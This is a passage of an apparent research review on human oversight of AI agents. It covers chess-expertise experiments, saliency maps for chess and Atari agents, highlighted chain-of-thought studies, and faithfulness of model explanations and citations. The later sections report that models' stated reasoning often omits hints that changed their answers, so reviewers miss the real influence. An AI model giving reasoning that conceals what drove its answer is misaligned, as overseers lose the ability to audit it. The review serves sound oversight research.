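| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

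Every expert who missed the short checkmate found it once the familiar one was gone, so they had the knowledge they needed. The researchers measured the size of the effect by comparing experts who saw the position with the familiar checkmate to weaker players who saw it without. International masters did about as well as Class A players, masters about as well as Class B, and candidate masters the same as Class C. Each gap is about three standard deviations, or 600 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 600 points higher should score about 97% against the weaker one.

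The groups were small, and comparing two scores of 0% can't show how large a gap is. Bilalić and colleagues got firmer numbers from a second experiment, in which they asked 36 new experts for the best move in positions that offered a good familiar move and a better, less familiar one. On the four harder problems, grandmasters and international masters found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Class A, B and C players found it 91%, 66% and 47% of the time when the familiar move wasn't available. The familiar move again lowered experts' performance to a level similar to that of players about three standard deviations weaker.

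In the smothered-mate problem, every player saw the familiar checkmate first and then looked for a shorter one, including the experts who failed to find it. Those who found it took a median of 7 to 10 seconds, and those who didn't gave up after 8 or 9, so the strongest players did not succeed by searching longer. Bilalić and colleagues think the better move came to these players more readily because they had stored it with more of the patterns that bring it to mind.

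Other experts underestimated the effect. Twelve players who saw both solutions predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter checkmate, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did. An organisation that asks its senior staff how reliably their colleagues would catch a flaw may get similarly optimistic answers.

Bilalić and colleagues concluded that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more". Their results support this for chess, but the skill required is very high. Candidate masters are three standard deviations above the average rated player, a level reached by about one player in 740 if ratings follow a bell curve, and none of those tested solved the smothered-mate problem. Few organisations could staff a review team with people more skilled than that. The difficulty of finding the alternative also matters. On a fifth, easier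 problem in the second experiment, all the experts found the better move, while fewer than half of the Class C players did.

A familiar reason for rejecting something can mislead experts too. In a third experiment, 12 specialists in one opening correctly judged a position in which a standard plan worked, and then one in which a single changed detail made it fail. A third position kept that detail but included other changes that made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and the other eight players did not. Most of the players mentioned the plan but dismissed it. A reviewer who has learned that a certain shortcut in code is unsafe could likewise reject it in a case where the agent has dealt with the danger.

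### What players look at while they search for alternatives

Players in these experiments said they were looking for a better move. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, also from 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet checked this with an eye tracker. They gave the smothered-mate position to one group of candidate masters and the control position to another. As before, nobody in the first group found the short checkmate and everyone in the second group did.

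Players in the first group believed they were looking for something other than the smothered mate, and said so, but their gaze kept returning to its pieces and squares. They spent little time looking at the squares they needed for the shorter mate. Players with the control position at first divided their attention evenly between relevant and irrelevant squares, but their gaze settled on the relevant ones shortly before they announced the solution.

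*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a 2010 review by the same researchers, explains this as a loop. A familiar situation activates stored knowledge of how to handle it. That knowledge directs attention to whatever fits, and what the person then notices makes the first idea look even better, while the person still feels open-minded. The effect can also continue after its cause is gone. Experts who had first seen the position with the smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the control position, while a comparable group who saw only the control took 37 seconds.

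Time spent looking at an area is an imperfect measure of being stuck on it. Sheridan and Reingold point out that a player who has already found a better move elsewhere may look back at the first area to see how that move affects the pieces there. In their 2013 experiment, they therefore also counted how often players returned to an area and measured how long they stayed each time. The players who found the better move made short, frequent visits to the area of the familiar move, which is consistent with that kind of checking.

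### When the familiar move is a blunder

In the same experiment, Sheridan and Reingold also tested what happens when the familiar idea is bad. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices four problems, mixed with eight others to disguise the purpose. Each of the four seemed to offer a well-known checkmate in one corner of the board, but a defending piece prevented it. In one problem, the tempting move still improved White's position, though a move elsewhere was stronger. In the other three, it was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White's position.

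On the first problem, the tempting move was good but a stronger one was available, and 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose the tempting one. On the three blunder problems, no expert chose the tempting move, and most novices avoided it too. On the first problem, players who chose the tempting move kept looking at its corner until the end of the trial, while the nine experts who found the stronger move gradually looked away. On the blunder problems, both experts and novices gradually looked away.

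Sheridan and Reingold attribute the difference to feedback. A player who imagines the next few moves after a blunder sees that it loses material and has a reason to look elsewhere, whereas a decent move gives no such warning. The comparison includes only one problem in which the familiar move was decent, so part of the difference could come from peculiarities of that position. Still, the result on that problem agrees with the earlier experiments, where the familiar solution also worked.

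The same distinction applies to an agent's reasoning. An ordinary check exposes gross faults, such as code that does not run or a total that doesn't match its column. Experts should be good at catching these even when their first impression is favourable. Plausible but inferior reasoning reaches a sensible-looking answer by a method that does not support it, as in the fruit-fly analysis, so nothing in the output prompts the reviewer to look again. A test that contains only gross faults would therefore overestimate reviewers' sensitivity to the plausible kind.

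The comparison with chess is limited, though, because most of these experiments measured failure to find something better rather than acceptance of something false. A player who chooses a five-move checkmate over a three-move one still wins. The interviews in Sheridan and Reingold's study come closer to showing false acceptance. Of the eight experts who chose the tempting move in the first problem, two had not ruled out a checkmate that did not exist. They had recognised a familiar pattern and missed the defender that spoiled it. Four of the eight novices made the same mistake.

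### When the explanation opens with its answer

In chess, the first idea usually comes from the player's memory. An overseer often gets it from the agent, because an explanation may state the conclusion before the reasons. Stating the conclusion first may affect a reviewer as the smothered mate affected the players, though this is an inference that these experiments did not test. If the reviewer has often seen that conclusion be right, it would bring to mind the usual case for it. The reviewer would then read each step for its fit with that case and give less attention to details that suggest a different conclusion, while still feeling that they were checking the explanation.

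Some evidence suggests that ideas from outside can have this effect. In Luchins's experiment, people learned their recipe from practice problems he had chosen. The 2010 review also describes a memory experiment in which people tried to name the American states, and those given some of the names as examples recalled fewer than those given none. But neither experiment involved judging someone else's argument.

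Highlights could make the problem worse. If a chess program had recommended the smothered mate and shown a saliency map for its choice, the map would probably have marked many of the squares the candidate masters already could not stop looking at, and few of the squares they needed to see to find the other checkmate.

There are also reasons to doubt the inference. A reviewer who knows the conclusion knows what the steps are supposed to establish, and may more easily notice when they don't. A suspicious reviewer may treat the opening claim as something to refute. Reviewers may reject a plainly wrong conclusion as readily as the experts rejected the blunders. An auditor also has a narrower task than a chess player, because the auditor only has to find one broken step, not produce a better answer.

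An experiment could settle much of this by giving reviewers the same reasoning with the conclusion either first or last. Some arguments would be sound, some would contain a gross fault, and some would contain a plausible one. If the inference is right, putting the conclusion first should increase false acceptances mainly for the plausible faults. If reviewers also accept more sound arguments, with no change in d′, putting the conclusion first has only made them more lenient. A third group could judge each case before seeing the agent's answer, to show how reviewers do without a first idea from the agent.

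## Highlights on a chessboard and what skilled players do with them

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a way of computing saliency maps for chess moves, and tested the maps on skilled players. Players who saw SARFA's maps solved more puzzles, but the experiment did not test whether they could catch a bad move.

### How SARFA scores a piece

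SARFA needs a program that gives every legal move a value, an estimate of how well the game will go after that move. SARFA explains the move with the highest value. It removes one piece, has the program value the moves again, and compares the two sets of values. It does this for every piece except the kings, because a position without a king is illegal.

The comparison starts with how much of its lead the chosen move loses. SARFA converts the values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and subtracts the chosen move's share after the removal from its share before:

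p = e^(value of chosen move) ÷ sum of e^(value) over all moves

Δp = p(before) − p(after)

SARFA also checks whether the removal changed how the other moves compare with one another. It sets the chosen move aside, converts the remaining values into shares in the same way, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how far one set of shares differs from another. If r is a move's share before the removal and r′ its share afterwards, then:

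D = sum of r′ × ln(r′ ÷ r)

K = 1 ÷ (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp)

K is 1 when the other moves keep the same shares and falls towards 0 as those shares change. The final score, S, is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so S is low whenever either is low.

Suppose the program has three moves with values of 2, 1 and 0, and chooses the first. That move's share is 0.67. The table shows three pieces whose removal has different effects.

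| Values after removal | Chosen move's share | Δp | D | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 0 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The piece in the top row gets a high score because only the chosen move depends on it. The piece in the middle row scores 0 because losing it makes every move equally worse. The piece in the bottom row doesn't help the chosen move, but without it another move would be better. Puri and colleagues wanted such pieces to score low, but here the penalty only reduces the score from 0.58 to 0.55. Highlighting that piece may still be reasonable, since it is part of why the program preferred one move to another. But on the board, the highlight would look much like one on a piece that makes the chosen move work.

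The scores also depend on the units. Chess programs often express values in hundredths of a pawn. If the moves have values of 200, 100 and 0, the chosen move's share is practically 1, and it stays practically 1 if removing a piece cuts the move's value to 150. That piece would then score about 0, even though removing it lowers the move's value by half a pawn.

Puri and colleagues compared SARFA with two older methods developed for Atari video games. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) score an object by how far the chosen action's value falls when they hide it. By that rule, the piece in the middle row would score 1 and the piece in the bottom row would score 0. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blur part of the screen and add up the changes across all actions,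 so their maps also mark things that affect only the actions the agent rejected. In one chess position, both methods mark White's queen, which plays no part in the winning move.

### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

Puri and colleagues gave forty good club players, rated between 1600 and 2000, fifteen puzzles with an average difficulty rating of 1800. The players were well below the level of the masters in the memory and eye-tracking studies. Each puzzle appeared either without marks or with a map from one of the three methods.

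| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

The paper's text conflicts with the last row of the table. It describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better" than no map, but players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without a map and took 25 seconds longer. According to the introduction, SARFA also cut solving time by 31% compared with existing approaches, while the table gives 6% against one older method and 34% against the other. The 24.60% figure therefore needs caution, especially as Puri and colleagues used their own version of Iyer and colleagues' method.

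The paper reports no significance tests and does not say how many attempts each condition had. Forty players and fifteen puzzles make 600 attempts. If these were divided evenly among the conditions, SARFA's marks added about 24 solutions in 150 attempts. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the attempts were independent, but the same players and puzzles recur throughout, so the uncertainty is greater than that calculation implies.

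If the two low figures are even roughly right, bad highlights led players to solve fewer puzzles than the about 57% they could have solved by ignoring the marks. Puri and colleagues noticed that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues often confused players by marking pieces unrelated to the solution. Skill at this level, then, did not stop players from following unhelpful marks.

SARFA's success is harder to apply to oversight. The engine's move was the solution to each puzzle, so a map of the pieces behind that move was a hint. Players never had to decide whether to accept a flawed move shown with its map, so the study cannot show how often they would wrongly accept one or whether the map would help them audit a move.

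### Agreement with three experts

Puri and colleagues also compared the maps with human judgement. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that were important for finding the one correct move in each of 100 puzzles. A piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it. SARFA matched these choices better than the older methods, with an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning it would score a randomly chosen important piece above a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92% of the time. The harmonic mean also did better than Δp or K alone.

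Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that this comparison measures how well a map matches human reasoning, not how well it matches the agent's. The two may well coincide on puzzles that the engine solves correctly. But when an agent has a bad reason for its move, an accurate map should differ from the experts' marks. A designer who chose the method that best matched those marks could end up with one that makes a faulty agent look sensible.

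### A checkmate that depends on an unmarked bishop

White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White moves the rook to e8, giving check along the back rank, and Black's own pawns stop the king from leaving it. If Black also has a bishop on b7, this is checkmate. If the bishop is on d6 instead, Black can move it to f8, between the rook and the king, so it is not checkmate.

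Suppose an agent overlooks the bishop in both positions and chooses Re8 because it expects checkmate. Removing any of the three black pawns would give the king an escape square, so Re8 would lose value and SARFA would mark that pawn. Removing the bishop wouldn't change any of the agent's values, so Δp and S would both be 0. The formula can't score the rook, because removing it makes Re8 impossible, but SARFA's published examples mark the moving piece. The map would therefore show the rook and the same three pawns in both positions.

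All of those marks are accurate. The agent is right in the first position but wrong in the second because of a piece that has no mark. The missing mark is not a warning in itself. With the bishop on b7, the checkmate works with or without it, so a sound program would probably leave the bishop unmarked too.

SARFA highlights pieces that support a move, so it might not mark the bishop on d6, which refutes Re8, even for an agent that had noticed the bishop. Removing the bishop would make Re8 stronger, so Δp would be negative and the score would usually fall below 0, outside the range that Puri and colleagues define.

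With ten pieces on the board, any of the forty players would probably have seen the bishop. But people also miss defenders, as two of Sheridan and Reingold's experts did. A map that marked only the familiar checkmate would give a player who had missed one no reason to look again.

### Scoring pieces in combination

Removing one piece at a time can also miss important pieces. If two pieces guard the same escape square, removing either one leaves the square guarded, so both may go unmarked. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, deals with this by averaging a participant's effect over every combination of the others. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the method with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats. Any two parties can pass a bill.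 If all three vote for it, the bill would still pass if any one of them withdrew, so removing parties one at a time would give each a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies this idea to chess. The scores explain the program's evaluation of the position, and each score's sign shows which side the piece helps. In one example, White's pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour, because without it White could give checkmate in several of the reduced positions. The number of combinations doubles with each extra piece, so the practical limit is about 14 pieces besides the kings. The Re8 position has eight, which makes 256 combinations.

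A piece that the agent overlooks never changes the agent's output, so the piece's Shapley value is exactly zero. In an evaluation of the whole position, a zero might be a useful clue, because a bishop is normally worth a good deal and a player who saw one scored at zero would have reason to suspect the agent. A zero in a map for a single move gives no such reason, since many pieces are irrelevant to any given move. Beechey and colleagues warn more generally that explanations mislead when it is unclear whether they concern an agent's behaviour, its outcomes or its predictions.

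Nobody has tested whether players would notice the zero. Spinnato's paper contains no study with players. It also cautions that a score averages over many hypothetical positions and does not show what would happen if the piece were removed from the actual position.

### Faults people have found with maps

Experiments with video games come closer to an audit. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint" pixels to the screen in Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, and trained an agent that learned to rely on them. When people watched the agent without a map, 67.7% thought it mainly used the ball, but when they watched with a map, 67.7% said it was using the hint pixels. This is good evidence that a highlight can expose a fault when it marks something that should not matter, as with the ruler beside the mole.

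Reviewers can also spot omissions, though these are harder to see. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how Greydanus and colleagues examined an agent that was playing Ms. Pac-Man badly. The maps showed that it was not attending to the ghosts it had to avoid. But the researchers already knew that something was wrong and that ghosts matter. To learn from what is unmarked, a reviewer similarly needs to know what should be marked, and experts are more likely to know this.

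Other results are less favourable to saliency maps. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues showed each participant a game-playing agent's saliency maps, its expected rewards, both or neither. Only eight people pointed out a bug in the agent, and all eight had seen the rewards. The maps did help people notice how the agent's behaviour changed when it was about to lose. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports an earlier study in which adding saliency maps to selected game scenes did not improve people's understanding of an agent's strategy.

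*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a task that would suit the Re8 problem. The researchers told participants that an agent had a faulty sensor and asked which of four kinds of object it could not see. The explanations were altered game images. A chess version could instead show the agent's move and its map, and ask which piece the agent had overlooked.

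### Whether the marks report real causes

All of this assumes that a saliency map correctly shows what the agent relied on. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from Atari games, which researchers have also used for most of their saliency experiments, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, only three of which had further experimental support. They then tested some claims of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the maps often highlight the area around a gap in the wall of bricks, and people had inferred that the agent aims for such gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways, the highlighting around the gap became stronger or weaker depending on the gap's position. If the agent had a general idea of a gap,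 the highlighting should not have changed.

In Amidar, a maze game, saliency maps strongly marked the score shown on the screen. Atrey and colleagues altered that number in four ways. The agent played worse, by different amounts, but the marks on the score changed little. The agent did depend on the score, but the marks gave little indication of how it used it. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment.

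Huber and colleagues tested SARFA and four other methods on four Atari agents. They covered the whole screen, uncovered pixels a few at a time, starting with those a map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. With black covers, SARFA was the best method for Pac-Man, scoring 1.70 against 0.06 for a random map. With random noise as the cover, it scored −0.74, below the random map's −0.22. When they rebuilt the SARFA maps using noise, the score with noise covers rose to 1.12, but the score with black covers fell to about the random map's level. The maps thus mainly showed how sensitive the agent was to one particular way of covering pixels.

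This problem may be smaller in chess, where removing a piece usually leaves a position that the program can evaluate. But removing a pawn also opens a file and changes the material balance, so the program may respond to those changes rather than to the pawn's role in the chosen move.

Methods of this kind also rely only on a program's final output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined a chess-playing neural network layer by layer. In one position, a move had about 83% of the probability in the middle layers but only 32% at the output, where another move had 53%. A removal map for the final choice would not show that the network had earlier favoured a different move. A network's attention weights do not necessarily explain its choice either. The chess network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) had attention maps that changed little between positions and mostly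 followed the ways pieces move, even when the piece in question was no longer on the board.

A firmer test would need an agent whose workings are fully known. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, write that explanations of complex agents still lack this kind of check. They have rebuilt the Atari console itself as a program in which every step is known and gradient methods can run. So far they have used it only to trace qualitatively how the joystick affects the screen.

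### How people explain what they see

Some researchers use "saliency map" to mean a record of where people look. Le Louedec, Guntz and colleagues (2019) use it this way for chess players in *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction*. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, compared maps of this kind with the saliency maps that explainable AI produces. They tracked the eyes of 62 people who named the object in a photograph and then explained in writing how they knew.

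People looked around the picture more while explaining than while naming. Maps computed from an image-recognition model resembled their gaze during explanation more closely than their gaze during naming, especially for people who explored widely. Methods that hide parts of the image matched human gaze better than a gradient-based method did. But the maps resemble only part of what people do when explaining. People who explored widely wrote more about visible features, while those with a more focused gaze used more concepts. Other people identified the object 63% of the time from the focused group's text alone, compared with 53% from the explorers' text.

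Chess explanations need concepts too. In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, the engine sacrifices its queen on h7, and SARFA marks the queen, a rook and a bishop. Only the accompanying text explains that the king has to take the queen, that the rook then gives checkmate on h5, and that the bishop guards the escape square on g6. A strong player can work this out from the three marks, but cannot tell from them whether the engine calculated the same line.

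Judging a map by eye is also unreliable. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether maps fitted the objects in photographs, and found that they were more likely to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. A map that marks nearly everything may therefore look acceptable, but in the chess study, players found fewer correct solutions with maps that had many irrelevant marks than with no map.

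## Highlights in written reasoning when the answer is right and when it is wrong

In a study of highlights in written reasoning, people caught fewer wrong answers with highlights than without. The chess players who saw SARFA's maps in an earlier study never had to judge a wrong move.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting a language model. A chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then writes its working with the same tags around the places where it uses those facts. The screen shows each number as a colour, so a reader can trace a phrase in the answer back to the question. The prompt includes eight worked examples of the format. Tagging also made the models more accurate, by two to three percentage points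 on average for most kinds of task.

### Sixty-three students and a two-minute limit

For their user study, Nguyen and colleagues took 60 correct and 60 incorrect tagged answers to arithmetic problems and reading-comprehension questions. They made a second set with the same wording by deleting the tags. Sixty-three undergraduate and graduate students each judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

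The last two columns give d′ (how well the students told right from wrong) and c (how strict they were).

| | Average time | Correct answers recognised | Wrong answers recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62 seconds | 78.82% | 72.21% | 1.39 | −0.11 |
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 84.48% | 54.83% | 1.14 | −0.45 |

Students with highlights recognised 54.83% of the wrong answers and accepted the other 45.17%. Their d′ is therefore z(0.8448) − z(0.4517) = 1.014 + 0.121, or about 1.14. Highlights made them faster and more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong.

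The evidence is stronger for the shift towards acceptance than for the fall in sensitivity. Each percentage is based on about 160 judgements at most. If those judgements were independent, the difference in c would be about three times its standard error, but the difference in d′ would be only slightly larger than its standard error. The fall in d′ could therefore be due to chance, though there is no sign here that highlights improved it.

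These figures are also uncertain because they pool people who may have had very different criteria. For example, if two reviewers each have a d′ of 2, but one is strict (c = 1) and the other lenient (c = −1), together they accept 74% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.28. Scores on wrong answers varied more among students who saw highlights, while scores on correct answers varied more among those who didn't, so it is hard to say for which group pooling lowered d′ more.

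Nguyen and colleagues also counted an answer as rejected if the student ran out of time. The group without highlights was slower and may have run out of time more often, which would make it look stricter and better at catching errors. But if the groups otherwise judged alike and nobody with highlights ran out of time, the group without them would have had to time out on about 38% of its wrong answers to produce the whole gap. That seems like a lot for people who averaged 62 seconds.

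Students accepted some wrong answers in which the highlights did not mark the source of the error. A passage about an American football game described two field goals by a kicker in the fourth quarter and then a third that ended the game. The model did not tag the third and answered "2". In another problem, a man had 90 yen towards a festival costing 420 yen, and a youth club would pay a fifth of the cost. The model tagged the right facts and worked out the club's share, 84 yen, but never subtracted it. In a third problem, it tagged the right facts but multiplied 17 by 241 to get 4,100 instead of 4,097.

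In the two arithmetic cases, the highlights correctly showed that the numbers came from the question, but the model made a mistake in using them. A student who checked that the colours matched would have found nothing wrong. That may be why the highlights made people more accepting, though the study did not test this.

### How often the model has to be right

Half the answers in the study were wrong, which is more than most users would meet. If the model is right in a share p of cases, a reviewer's overall accuracy is

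accuracy = p × (correct answers recognised) + (1 − p) × (wrong answers recognised)

Highlights raise accuracy by 5.66 points when the model's answer is correct and lower it by 17.38 points when the answer is wrong. If p is the share of answers the model gets right, the two effects cancel when 5.66p = 17.38(1 − p), which gives p = 0.754. Highlights therefore raise overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time.

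| Model is right | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000, without | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76.2% | 72.6% | 111 | 181 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 69 | 113 |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 28 | 45 |

False acceptances rise by about 63% in every row because the model's error rate changes the number of wrong answers but not the share of them that reviewers accept.

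Nguyen and colleagues did a similar calculation for 17 sets of test questions and estimated that highlights would raise reviewers' accuracy by 3.33 points on average. Models were right at least 80% of the time on most of these sets. The calculation estimated that highlights would lower reviewers' accuracy on SpartQA, a set about spatial relations. Models with tags were right 59 to 72% of the time on that set.

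However, when the model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer without reading the reasoning scores 90%, well above both groups of students. By the same formula, accepting everything beats both groups once the model is right more than about 78% of the time. Highlights give the best accuracy of the three only when the model is right between about 75% and 78% of the time.

Highlights save a useful amount of time. At these speeds, a reviewer would check about 76 answers an hour with highlights and 58 without. If one answer in ten is wrong, the reviewer would catch about four errors an hour either way, but would accept 3.4 wrong answers an hour with highlights and 1.6 without. Highlights might suit a reviewer who can only sample from a large backlog, but they are much less suitable for one who must approve every item.

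The students were not selected for expertise, and the problems needed little special knowledge. An expert might have a higher d′ to begin with or be less inclined to follow the colours, but the study can't show whether either is true. Its short time limit may also have made the students more dependent on the highlights.

### Tags a model writes about itself

A computed highlight records an experiment on the model, such as removing a chess piece and measuring what changes, whereas a tag in Highlighted Chain of Thought is part of the text the model writes. When Nguyen and colleagues prepared their first examples by hand, they tagged a phrase if deleting it would make the question unanswerable. The model imitates the format of those examples without performing the deletion test. A reader can check that a tagged fact is in the question, but the tag doesn't measure what influenced the answer.

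Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured how much a model's answer and its own explanation depend on the same words. They ranked the words in the question by their influence on the answer, then by their influence on the explanation the model wrote afterwards. The average correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.11 and 0.22 with a method that masks words and between 0.39 and 0.46 with one that uses gradients.

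Admoni and colleagues found that agreement between the computed highlights and the model's own account was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a mismatch would not have warned a reviewer of an error. They could train a model to bring the two rankings closer together, but the improvement under one method of computing highlights did not carry over to the other. Computed highlights therefore do not provide a single standard for judging a model's account of itself. The study tested only two small models.

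Highlights of single words may also carry too little information. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had one language model predict how another would answer a new question about a passage. Naming the sentence that had most influenced an earlier answer raised prediction accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the most influential words changed it by about one point at most. The answering model's step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy most, by 18 to 24 points. But one model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers, so much of the gain came from information about the passage. The study tested prediction rather than auditing and had no human participants.

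### Whether the written steps are the ones the model used

Highlighting parts of a model's stated reasoning will not reveal what influenced its answer if the reasoning does not reflect those influences. Researchers often test whether it does by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. They keep the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

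*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Keyword counts showed acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private thinking but only 28.6% of their answers, so a reviewer who sees only the answer would usually see no sign of the hint. The rates also depend on the scoring method, as three automatic methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

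Another test is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a small model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on a standard set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.9% on a harder set of reasoning problems. The alterations differed between the two sets, but the gap was no smaller when Jia and Mu changed only numbers, with 64.5% of those changes leading to wrong answers on difficult arithmetic.

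Nguyen and colleagues built their arithmetic questions from variants of the same school problems. These problems are easy for the model, so a highlighted step may have had little effect on its answer.

It is also hard to choose which steps to highlight by reading them. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by having a model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then comparing how often the model reached its original answer. In one trace, two steps began with "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested a possible error. The first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

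In Du and colleagues' main tests, only about 2% of the steps were important by this measure. They trained language models to find those steps from the text alone and looked at the 0.5% of steps the models ranked highest. Of these, 55 to 60% were important when the trace ended in a wrong answer, compared with only 8 to 16% when it ended in a right one. People might be better or worse than these models at finding the important steps.

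A step's importance to the model also differs from its importance to the argument. Du and colleagues point out that a logically necessary step can score zero because the model would have reached the same answer from any point. An auditor still has to check that step, but highlights showing what influenced the model could leave it unmarked.

Some results on newer and larger models are less discouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and found that larger models' edits succeeded more often. However, one style of prompt produced edits that looked more like human reasoning but succeeded less often. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that many existing tests do not suit explanations a model writes about itself, because the tests change the input and models can react to small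 changes in wording for reasons unrelated to the explanation. This is a reason to distrust the exact percentages, but not a reason to trust the explanations.

### Citations that support a claim the model already had

A citation works much like a tag, except that it points to an outside document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. If a model states from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

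van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small Llama model for the parts that decide whether to add a citation. They copied internal values from a run with a relevant document into a run with an irrelevant one, and the reverse, to see which values switched the citation on or off. Much depended on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, so the citation may come from a process that runs alongside the answering.

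An auditor can still use an unfaithful citation if it is correct, because anyone can open the document and compare it with the claim. The citation does harm when a reviewer takes it as proof that the model consulted the document, and so doesn't check the document themselves.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people use explanations and links. Each of 308 American adults received eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The d′ and c values below come from applying the same formulas to the pooled acceptance rates.

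| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The first d′ is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones. Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, as highlights did for the students, while links mostly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links brought back most of the false acceptances that the links had prevented.

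These links were real and generally accurate, unlike some AI systems' sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may reflect differences in how careful they were.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, although the text was short and needed no special knowledge. They accepted 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, so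 other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

### Marks on suspected faults

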